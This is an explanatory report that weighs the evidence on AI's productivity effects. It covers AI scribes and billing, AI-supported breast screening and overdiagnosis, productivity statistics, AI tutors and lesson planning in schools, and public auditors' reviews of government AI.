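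The best evidence on whether clinicians with AI scribes see more patients comes from a larger, non-randomized study that followed five American hospitals for more than two years, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Clinicians with scribes spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation but only 13 minutes less in the electronic record overall, so they apparently used some of the saved time for other work there. They saw about one more patient every two weeks. If a visit takes 25 minutes, they used about 12 of the 65 minutes they saved each week to see patients.

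Scribes seem to do more for clinicians' well-being. In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, on a scale from 0 to 4, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. The Wisconsin trial also found less exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfillment. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so their survey answers may partly reflect pleasure at getting one.

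Studies without a control group report larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before they got a scribe and again after 30 days. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, for example if clinicians signed up during an unusually bad month.

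The 2026 review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers 13 studies of AI scribes and reports low confidence in the time savings. On average, documentation time fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the margin of error ranges from a large saving to a moderate increase.

Scribes' error rates are harder to determine. UCLA physicians said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". They reported one mild case of harm in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, which is reassuring, but physicians can only report mistakes they notice. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the accuracy of these tools may be difficult to verify.

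### Larger claims in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has claimed much larger savings, such as 43 minutes a day per person in its Copilot trial, a figure that rested on nominated case studies. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) also gives an estimate of 400,000 hours saved a month. That is about what the trial's 30,000 participants would save at 43 minutes a day, but far less than the 505,000 staff now getting Copilot would save at that rate.

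The purchase may still be worthwhile. Constantin puts the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person. If an hour of staff time is worth £25, each person has to put about ten saved hours to good use to cover that cost. If staff save 12 minutes a day, as the tax office found, this would take less than three months, although training and support would add to the cost.

The best British evidence on scribes is from Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tested a scribe made by the British company Tortus. At the main sites, observers timed clinicians first without the scribe and then with it. With the scribe, clinicians spent 86.5% of a consultation talking to or examining the patient, up from 70%, and appointments were 8% shorter.

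*47 minutes back per shift*, a page by the scribe's maker, TORTUS, reports that the scribe saved 47 minutes per shift in an emergency department and that clinicians saw 13.4% more patients. The figures come from 24 clinicians and 4,664 patient visits over six months. There was no control group, so a change in staffing or patient arrivals could also have raised the number of patients seen per shift.

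| Study | Comparison | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | Random assignment | 9.5% per note with Nabla, no clear change with DAX |
| Wisconsin trial | Random order of starting | 22 minutes a day |
| Five US hospitals | Clinicians with and without scribes, not random | 16 minutes a day |
| English emergency department | Before and after | 47 minutes a shift |
| NHS Copilot trial | None | 43 minutes a day |

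Great Ormond Street Hospital's report scales up the emergency department result to all 11,055 emergency doctors in England. It projects 9,259 extra patients a day, worth £658 million a year, and £176 million in reduced documentation time. It assumes doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more patients.

The projection looks too high. If a doctor works 225 shifts a year, 9,259 extra patients a day comes to about 1.4 per shift, but the trial found about one. Adding the two sums of money would also count the same saved minutes twice. And an emergency department can't treat more patients than arrive. Once doctors had cleared the queue, a faster scribe would shorten waits, which patients would value, but it wouldn't increase the number treated.

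An earlier phase of the same project suggests that gains in simulations may not hold when a tool is scaled up. The scribe shortened 48 simulated consultations with actors by 26%. In real outpatient clinics, consultation length didn't change, and reviewers found no consistent improvement in notes and letters. The reviewers disagreed so much in their scores that the hospital stopped scoring documents in the final phase.

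NHS England's own estimates are more cautious. *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026) says the evidence for scribes is weaker than for more established technology. It puts the expected benefits of a program that includes scribes at £15.3 billion, after multiplying each projected benefit by a confidence figure of between 2% and 30%. Multiplied by the same figures, the £658 million would fall to between £13 million and £197 million. NHS England also does not yet count any of the staff time saved as freeing up cash.

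### When a fuller note raises the bill

In the United States, a scribe can also raise a clinic's income. Insurers pay for many visits by billing code, and they pay more for more complex visits. These are administered prices, set by an insurer or government instead of a market. The physician's note has to justify the code, so a fuller note can justify a higher payment for the same visit.

Suppose an insurer pays $90 for a simpler visit and $130 for a more complex one, and a scribe's notes move 200 of a physician's visits a year into the higher category. The clinic earns $8,000 more. If the scribe costs $2,500, the clinic's accounts show a gain of $5,500, but patients received the same care. The $8,000 came from the insurer, which will probably recover it through premiums. The public is better off only if the time the scribe saved is worth more than $2,500.

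Higher billing seems to be common after health systems adopt AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* found a shift toward higher-paid outpatient codes at six health systems. Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes insurance claims, linked about $2.3 billion of extra spending, including about $1.67 billion for outpatient care, to more aggressive billing that AI makes possible, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*.

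Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all said in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Providers and insurers disagree about the cause. Vendors advertise the extra revenue. A case study of the scribe Suki reported gains of up to $1,000 a month per clinician, according to Axios.

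But extra revenue can also come from extra care. Advisory Board cites a study from the University of California, San Francisco, in which physicians with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year. One extra patient every two weeks, at $130 a visit, would bring in roughly that much. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that revenue at Riverside, another American health system, rose without more visits.

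Defenders of scribes reply that the old notes were incomplete. A busy physician may have adjusted a patient's blood pressure medicine during a visit about a sore knee and recorded only the knee. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, accepts that the higher codes may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*. In the Wisconsin trial, diagnostic billing codes became more accurate with the scribe, which supports this explanation.

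An audit of maternity care supports the insurers. Dashevsky (2026) reports that one Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer checked a hospital system that recorded unusually many cases of anemia after childbirth and found that fewer than 20% of those cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer had picked an extreme case, so the share of unjustified codes is probably much lower elsewhere. The GAO considers the overall effect of these tools on health spending uncertain.

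Both sides could be right, since a scribe can record work that physicians used to leave out and also suggest unsupported diagnoses. Even if every new code is correct, the extra revenue isn't a gain in output, because the physician was already doing the work. Paying her for it may be fair, and a complete record may help the next doctor. But a health system that judges its scribe by revenue will count a transfer from insurers and patients as a benefit.

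### A trial that counted cancers

A Swedish trial of breast screening measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

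Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

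The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, and chance could easily produce that gap. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was noninferior, meaning not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and it was. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* is stronger than the data, because the aggressive and advanced cases are only some of those 82 and 93.

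Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, from 200,000 readings to about 112,000 for every 100,000 women. The trial shows that AI can replace a large amount of skilled work without harming patients, which none of the office trials could show. Countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, such as the United States, would not get this reduction because they have no second reading to drop.

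### What earlier detection is worth

It is less clear whether the extra detection is valuable. The share of cancers detected is the number found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, so readers can calculate how many cancers each group had from the published figures.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 4.96 | 6.40 | +1.44 |
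| Found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 | −0.21 |
| Total | 6.72 | 7.95 | +1.23 |

Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 1.23 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Some of these are probably cancers that doctors will find in the other group later, at the next screening or afterward. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman, who then goes through surgery, radiation and years of worry without any benefit.

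Overdiagnosis also makes the detection rate look better, because a harmless tumor that AI finds counts as a cancer detected, while a similar tumor missed in the other group is not counted.

Suppose a program screens 100,000 women with AI and finds 144 more cancers. If earlier treatment gains a woman half a QALY, worth £15,000 at £30,000 per QALY, and an overdiagnosis costs £19,000 in lost health and needless treatment, the value of the extra detection is

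144 × [(1 − o) × £15,000 − o × £19,000]

where o is the share of the extra cancers that are overdiagnosed. At 20%, the program gains about £1.2 million. At 60%, it loses about £0.8 million. It breaks even at 44%. These values are invented, but the sign of the answer depends on o for any plausible values.

The savings on reading are smaller but more certain. If each reading costs £4 and the AI costs £2 per woman, the program saves £352,000 on reading and spends £200,000 on the AI. The time saved leads to more care only if radiologists use it to read other scans, which they are likely to do where radiologists are in short supply.

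Researchers can estimate o by following both groups through later screenings. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the total in the group screened without AI should catch up as those cancers are detected. If the gap in total cancers persists for many years, much of it is overdiagnosis. It will take longer to establish whether fewer women die.

### Why national figures would miss these gains

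The ONS and NHS England both measure health care productivity, and their official estimates differ by more than any plausible effect of AI so far. The ONS covers the whole United Kingdom, including family doctors, while NHS England covers only the NHS trusts that run hospitals, ambulances, and mental health and community services in England.

| Growth in the year to March 2026 | Output | Inputs | Productivity |
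|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, as published in August 2026 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| ONS, as revised in November 2026 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| NHS England | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

About two-thirds of the gap comes from inputs. The ONS takes most of its spending data from the government's central accounts, while NHS England uses more recent internal data. NHS England adjusts total pay for official pay awards, according to its *NHS productivity growth estimate 2025/26 methodology*, so a trust that replaces an agency nurse with a cheaper employee records lower inputs even though the same number of nurses are at work. Trusts spent 42% less on agency staff between April and November 2025 than a year earlier, according to *Productivity plan* (O’Mahony, 2026), a paper for NHS England's board.

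The health department has called NHS England's measure more reliable than the ONS's because it uses established, quality-checked hospital data, according to Healthcare Management's *'We're turning a corner', Streeting hails NHS productivity growth*. NHS England's measure is more useful to managers because it is monthly and covers individual trusts. But the monthly spending data are unaudited, and NHS England describes the annual ONS figure as the most comprehensive in its methodology. The ONS advises against comparing the two directly.

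Even the ONS revises its figures a lot. Its estimate of healthcare productivity growth in 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.1% and then to 1.5% in releases during 2026. Its uncertainty range for 2025, based on past differences between its early and final estimates, runs from −3.6% to 5.7%.

The effect of AI scribes would be too small to detect in a range that wide. A doctor who sees 50 patients a week and starts seeing one extra patient every two weeks sees 1% more. If every hospital doctor did that, and outpatient visits were a fifth of all health output, total health output would rise by 0.2%.

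These figures also leave out improvements in quality. NHS England counts a hip replacement the same however much it helps the patient, and the ONS has adjusted for quality only up to 2023. But fuller notes could raise measured output without any change in care, because NHS England groups hospital treatments partly by complexity and gives complex ones more weight. A scribe that recorded more complications could therefore make a trust look more productive.

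AI that removes the need for care could instead lower measured output. O'Mahony describes Dora, an AI system that phones suitable patients three weeks after cataract surgery to ask about their symptoms. English hospitals provide about 53 million follow-up appointments a year for £9 billion, or £170 each. If Dora's call replaces an appointment and the hospital doesn't record the call as one, measured output falls by about £170. O'Mahony acknowledges that many of the biggest technology projects could make measured activity look flat or falling.

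Measured productivity would also be a poor guide to AI's value in breast screening. NHS England's list of scans covers MRI, CT and most ultrasound, but not mammograms, so fewer readings would affect measured productivity only if a trust spent less. Detecting more cancers would raise output by leading to more operations, but surgery on a tumor that would never have harmed the woman would count as much as the same surgery that saved a life.

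## Schools: teachers' time and students' learning

AI makes education unusually hard to measure because it can do a pupil's homework, whereas in health care it can write a patient's notes but can't recover for her. A 14-year-old's essay on the French Revolution matters because writing it teaches the pupil something and lets her teacher see what she has learned. If AI writes it, the pupil may learn less while her essay, homework scores and coursework grades improve. Exams that pupils sit without AI are a safer guide, so the attainment adjustment in British official statistics is less exposed to this problem than a school's own grades are.

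### Scores with AI and scores without it

The best-known experiment on this gap involved about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some students a chatbot that answered math questions much as ChatGPT does, and others a version that guided them instead of giving answers. A control group practiced without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

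PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with a guided version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the control group, and the guided version's users scored about the same. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have bought the guided version for a large gain that didn't carry over to the exam, and might have bought the ordinary one too.

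*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county, about 80% of whom had started using AI by June 2025. After pupils started, their homework scores rose 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Marks per minute of homework therefore rose by about two-thirds, which would look like a large productivity gain in an office. But within six months, their scores on closed-book exams had fallen 20%.

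That study is observational. It compares the change in each AI user's scores with the change among pupils who never used AI, which is fair only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A pupil who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for that reason, and his exam scores would have fallen anyway. Pupils also reported their own start dates, although teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps.

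The size of the loss, 1.4 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), is another reason for caution. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread, which makes the loss larger in SD, and that it is about half as large in the usual single-subject units. Even 0.7 SD is about twice what the best one-to-one human tutoring adds. The losses on college and high school entrance exams reached full size only after two years, so those estimates depend on the few pupils who had started by mid-2023.

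About 81% of the pupils who used AI finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without it, which suggests they were copying answers. The learning losses were concentrated among them, while users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little. This fits the Turkish result, where a chatbot that gave pupils answers harmed their learning but one that withheld answers did not.

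AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test they took unaided, and the gain remained a week later. The quality of their essays changed little.

### Planning lessons

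Teachers' time is easier to measure than students' learning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them* reports on a trial of 259 teachers in the summer term of 2024. Researchers randomly assigned 34 English secondary schools to use ChatGPT, with a guide, to plan science lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds. Teachers in another 34 schools agreed to plan without AI.

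In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, an evaluation by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), teachers recorded their planning time in weekly diaries. In weeks six to ten, those with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on these lessons and the others spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. Diaries can exaggerate, as the office trials showed, but both groups kept them, so nobody had to guess how long planning would have taken without the tool.

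The trial also checked quality better than most office trials did. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, an independent panel of teachers ranked samples of the lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT. NFER found no evidence that quality differed, though that doesn't rule out a small difference. The panel also judged worksheets and slides, not lessons, and a good worksheet may teach less if the teacher hasn't thought through the topic.

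A later trial by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, measured effects on pupils instead. It randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant for preparing lessons. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important, and their motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Their average scores on externally run exams didn't change, but scores and confidence both fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

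The result for weaker teachers needs confirming, because if the average didn't move, either other teachers' pupils did slightly better or the overall loss was too small to detect. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft while weak ones use it unchanged, but the researchers neither watched lessons nor examined the materials. Teachers in the control group could also use any other AI tool, so the trial compares one customized assistant with whatever teachers chose. The trial used a model that is now well out of date.

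Both trials tested preparation, but marking raises a further problem. Suppose a teacher marks 120 essays a month at ten minutes each, and AI cuts that to three minutes each. She saves 14 hours, and a blind panel could check whether the AI's grades match hers. But she also learns from reading the essays when half the class has misunderstood a topic, and a trial that measured only time and agreement on grades would miss the loss of that information. If pupils also have AI write the essays, the school could record every essay as submitted and marked even if nobody had learned anything.

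### Three trials of AI tutors

In 2026 researchers published randomized trials of AI tutors in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland, with three very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in math at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
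| Who led the work | Teacher, with pupils in pairs | Pupils alone in supervised sessions | Students, if they chose to |
| Use of the AI | 69% reached 12 hours | Typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, mostly with other software | Courses without the tool |
| Measure | Independent math test | School district's math test | Final course grades |
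| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons. They set the goal, had pairs of pupils work through the topic with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, 2026) reports that 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% contained direct solutions. Google helped run this test of its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* notes that the analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils, leaving out about a fifth.

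In the Tennessee trial, access was just as easy, but pupils had to ask for help themselves. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Pupils practiced for about 30 minutes a week. In the second year, the typical pupil messaged the tutor in 17% of the exercise sessions where she had made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a math question or a step of reasoning, and many of the others were bare answers or "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, and pupils' use of it didn't detectably change.

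The gain in Tennessee therefore probably came from practice. Scores rose by about 0.007 SD per hour on the site. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the most effective classrooms. Among pupils with the program, those who mastered more skills improved more. Pupils who chatted more with the tutor did no better once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered.

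Low use is common. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils used an AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when their schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

A Maryland trial found that a course chatbot lowered grades, but so few students used it that the result is hard to believe. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors a chatbot for their course websites. The chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by a less certain 0.29 SD across all courses. But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it. If the chatbot harmed only its users, their grades would have had to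 fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to drop an average student into the bottom 1%.

The Maryland chatbot may have done harm indirectly, for example if an official tool made students feel freer to use ChatGPT on coursework, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers assigned instructors rather than students to groups, so a few strict graders in one group could have produced much of the gap. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students instead of answering them, so the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring.

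*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite in a larger set of universities. Instructors built AI tools for problems in their own classes, and learning rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared whole classes. Most of the classes were in applied science and technology, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

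Supervision seems to explain part of the pattern. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a running review of studies of AI in math learning, reports an average gain of 0.68 standard deviations where AI supplemented normal teaching and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher, though evidence on most such comparisons is still limited. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of pupils' routine of practicing a skill until they mastered it, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

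The comparison groups differ too. Tennessee's control pupils had their own remedial sessions, and 14 of the 18 schools used other math software in them, so the trial mostly measured the gain over other software. Control pupils in Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, had ordinary lessons. The Gemini classes also got tablets or computers and worked in pairs, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices and the pair work.

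Differences between the pupils may matter as much. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD higher a pupil started. Tennessee's pupils started about 0.67 SD below their schools' average. If the same pattern held there, they would gain about 0.13 SD, half the average gain in Sierra Leone. This estimate is rough because the pattern may not carry over to another country, but it suggests the two results are closer than they look.

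### From test scores to money

To compare tests with different marks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores:

d = (average with AI − average without AI)/SD

In an English trial of an AI tutor for science, pupils with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks and the others 11.39, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). The gap of 2.56 marks is 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard deviation of about 7.8 marks. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the tutor group. The true gain is smaller if the control group's dropouts were its strongest pupils, and larger if they were its weakest.

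A gain of 0.33 SD means little to a minister, so researchers often convert it into months of schooling by dividing it by what pupils normally gain in a month. The Sierra Leone researchers equate 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, which implies that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. In a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor in Arizona, heavier users scored 0.11 SD higher, and the study's sponsor equated that with three months, as Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports. (Heavier users may simply have been keener, so this gain may not be due to the tutor.)

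On the Arizona yardstick, Sierra Leone's gain would be about seven months instead of 14 to 20. The margin of error adds far more uncertainty than the choice of yardstick. The researchers' range for the gain is 0.027 to 0.488 SD, which converts to between an eighth of a year and more than three years.

Cost per pupil looks like a more solid measure, but it can overstate Khan Academy's advantage over human tutoring. A Khan Academy license costs about $15 per pupil a year, so with a gain of 0.07 SD, a school pays about $21 for each 0.1 SD. Intensive human tutoring adds 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year for several thousand dollars. At $3,000 and 0.3 SD, that is $1,000 for each 0.1 SD. But a school can't get four times the gain by buying a pupil four licenses. The $15 also excludes the cost of staff, who supervised sessions the district was already running. If a school had to hire someone at $40 an hour to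 supervise groups of six for half an hour a week over 36 weeks, the cost per pupil would rise to $135.

Khan Academy's founder prefers an effect of 0.14 SD in his post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated gain for a pupil who takes part for a full year. It assumes that pupils who caught up and left kept no benefit, so it is probably too high. Oreopoulos and Low's lower figure averages over everyone in the chosen grades' programs, including those pupils, and a district deciding whether to buy the program should use that figure.

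*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate school entrance test. The reference price for the human tutoring was $75 an hour. These gains show what a tutor can do for someone who uses it, and use was what was lacking in Tennessee.

Converting the gain into future earnings takes three more numbers:

value per pupil = d × f × k × E

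f is the share of the gain that lasts into adulthood, k is the proportional rise in earnings for each lasting SD, and E is lifetime earnings in today's money. The table uses Oreopoulos and Low's estimate of about 0.06 SD for a school year and the values one standard error above and below it. The other values are invented, and E is $600,000 throughout.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
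| Gain in the trial, in SD | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Share that lasts | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Rise in earnings per lasting SD | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Value per pupil | $90 | $900 | $4,500 |

The generous value is 50 times the cautious one. The trial's uncertainty accounts for a factor of about three, and the two assumptions about adult life account for a factor of 15. A longer trial could show how much of the gain lasts, but researchers would have to wait more than a decade to learn how it affects earnings. The public may also gain less than the pupil if her higher scores mostly help her beat other applicants to a job.

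Even the cautious value is six times the cost of the license. With the middle assumptions, a gain of 0.001 SD would pay for it, and no trial could detect a gain that small. By the same arithmetic, a tool that lowered scores by 0.02 SD would cost each pupil $300, and the Tennessee trial, with a standard error of 0.035 SD, would probably have missed it. The price of software this cheap hardly matters, so the decision depends on whether it improves learning.

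The value of teachers' time is also small compared with the value of pupils' learning. The 25 minutes a week saved in the English trial come to about 16 hours over a school year, worth perhaps $500 in salary. If a teacher has 100 pupils, a change of 0.0004 SD in what each of them learns would be worth $600. Saving that time therefore adds value if the teacher uses it to help pupils who are stuck, but loses value if the ready-made lessons are even slightly worse.

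## What auditors have checked and how a sound evaluation is designed

Few of the AI systems that governments use have been tested in randomized trials like those in schools and breast screening. Outside checks usually come from public auditors, such as the National Audit Office (NAO) in Britain or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States. Auditors are independent of the departments they examine and can demand their records, but they try to answer different questions from evaluators.

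### What an auditor can test

Auditors check that a department's accounts are accurate and that it spent its money on things the law allows. They also examine value for money, or whether the department got the results it wanted without spending more than it had to. British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy, so it can criticize how a benefit is run but not the decision to offer it.

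In the invented benefits office, an auditor could confirm that the AI cost $240,000, that the law lets a machine refuse a claim, and that the staff fell from 100 to 60. She could also decide a few hundred claims again herself and count the errors, much as Canadian auditors phoned their country's tax helplines to check the answers. But if she found that the AI got 6% of claims wrong, she couldn't tell whether that was good without knowing how often caseworkers would have been wrong on the same claims.

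An evaluation estimates what would have happened without the AI. It has to begin before the department starts using the AI, or at least while caseworkers still decide the same kinds of claims. An auditor normally comes later and depends on the records the department kept. Many audits of AI therefore examine whether the department can tell if its AI works.

### American and British audits

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has mostly examined how agencies manage AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that agencies hadn't met all the legal requirements for using AI, and that the government had no general guidance on how to buy it. GAO (July 2025) counted the AI uses that 11 agencies had reported, which rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text or images, accounted for nearly half of that growth, rising from 32 uses to 282.

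These counts are poor evidence of benefit, since a tool that ten officials use to tidy up their emails is given the same weight as one that screens a million claims. The benefits chapter of the same report, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management*, covers potential benefits that agencies themselves described. The report has no recommendations section.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined how agencies buy AI and recommended that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases, which they weren't regularly sharing. Officials told GAO that AI's costs were hard to understand and that technical experts who could judge suppliers' proposals were hard to find, according to the summary reposted in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. An agency that doesn't understand what its AI costs can't tell whether it is worth the money, even with good evidence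 of its benefits.

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Department of Defense oversees the responsible use of AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO recommended that the department's AI office define who does what in its coordinating forum and how often the forum meets, and fix its shortage of staff for this work. These recommendations are modest, but nobody can count the output of defense, so an auditor has little else to compare with the cost.

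The National Audit Office has come closer to judging results in *DWP's approach to innovation*, a value-for-money report published on October 21, 2026. It examined the Department for Work and Pensions, which spends £10.6 billion a year on running its services. Auditors studied six examples of innovation, including the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing and to write training materials. They found "indications of positive impact on customer service and productivity", but the published conclusion does not quantify that impact. They asked the department to apply good practice more consistently, share what it learns, and give staff the confidence to try new things within clear limits.

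A week earlier, the National Audit Office (NAO) had published a case study of how the ministry tested, introduced and evaluated Justice Transcribe, the tool that writes up probation meetings. The NAO offers it as a practical example for other managers, not as a verdict on value for money. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the case study estimates that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. At the ministry's assumed ten minutes per meeting, that would take 2.7 million meetings. Staff had used the tool for 1.2 million in its first ten months, so reaching the estimate would require either much heavier use or a larger saving per meeting. Nobody has yet published a comparison of officers with and without the tool, though readers may take the estimate as audited because it appears in an auditor's publication.

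Auditors also use AI, and describe its value in much the same way as other users do. GAO publishes a list of its own AI tools with a column headed "Potential Benefits". Brazil's Alice system, which scans government purchases for signs of fraud or error, prompted 203 audits in 2023 of contracts worth €4.15 billion. The money saved may be a small fraction of that amount.

### A slipping timetable

Britain's Public Accounts Committee took evidence on government AI in January 2025, based on an earlier NAO report, and published its findings that March, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. Its report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), warned that old computer systems and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk. Of the government's 72 highest-risk old systems, 21 had no funding for repairs. The committee also found that departments were slow to publish records of the algorithms they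 use.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted the work but has postponed most of it. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarizes an update the department sent the committee in May 2026.

| What the committee asked for | First date | Date as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money meant for repairing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
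| Set out how to close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Reported done on May 11 |
| Publish a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 |

The second item had already slipped once, from January to May, as PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported the previous December. On the new dates, the last item would arrive 21 months after the committee's report. The department says it needed time to find staff and that reorganizations got in the way. That is believable, and having a plan that works matters more than having it on time, but departments have meanwhile been buying AI without the framework.

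Even the finished item didn't satisfy the committee, whose chair wrote again in June. In his reply, the department's permanent secretary, Mian (2026), admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. The main result it will track is the share of civil servants who work in digital jobs, which it wants to raise from about 5% to 10% by 2030. But this share is an input, so government could meet the target without any service getting better or cheaper. Mian also promised to publish data on how digital services perform once the data are "sufficiently mature and consistent", but gave no date.

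The committee asked only for better records, though some critics wanted more. Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* explains that the charity had asked the committee to recommend impact assessments, audits and public oversight of government AI.

### How few governments measure

Britain is probably among the better countries on this. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 36 of its mostly rich member countries. Thirty-five of them use AI somewhere in government, but only 10 reported any study of its impact, financial or otherwise, and only 11 audit AI systems after putting them into use. Eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI.

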